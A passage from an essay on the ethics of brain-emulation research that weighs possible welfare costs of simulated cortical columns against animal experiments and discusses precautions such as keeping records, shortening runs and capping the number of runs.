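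One reply is that partial models are also a concern. Some already exist for the mouse cortex, and the board's largest welfare costs came from fragments. The lack of validated models doesn't settle the matter, because a model that matches no real brain may feel less than a mouse, or may feel something that no mouse does. Caviola and Saad's participants also thought that AI could speed up emulation. If it does, there may be less time to prepare than the field's history suggests.

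Another reply is that rules are easier to agree on before anyone depends on breaking them. Once a laboratory has decided that its simulations don't matter, it has strong reasons not to reconsider, because doing so would bring more work and arguments and might mean admitting a past wrong. The Carboncopies Foundation started its framework partly because it saw people in AI turn to ethics only after they had deployed the technology.

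These replies justify some precautions better than others. Keeping records, shortening runs and publishing results take little effort, and a laboratory could do all three from its first column. A hard cap on the number of columns is much harder to defend as long as its whole benefit depends on a 1% probability of consciousness and on the assumption that a column can suffer as much as a mouse. The case for a cap is stronger at step 3, because the probability is 30%, several theories imply that the model could be conscious, and each run uses so much computing that the laboratory has other reasons to limit the number of runs.

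The risk of driving research back to living mice is a reason to put emulation and animal experiments under one budget. If a series of emulation runs had an expected 95 hours of distress and replaced animal experiments that would cause 500, emulation would be the better choice under that budget. If every weight were set to 1, the same runs would count as 1,565 hours, and the animal experiments would do less harm.
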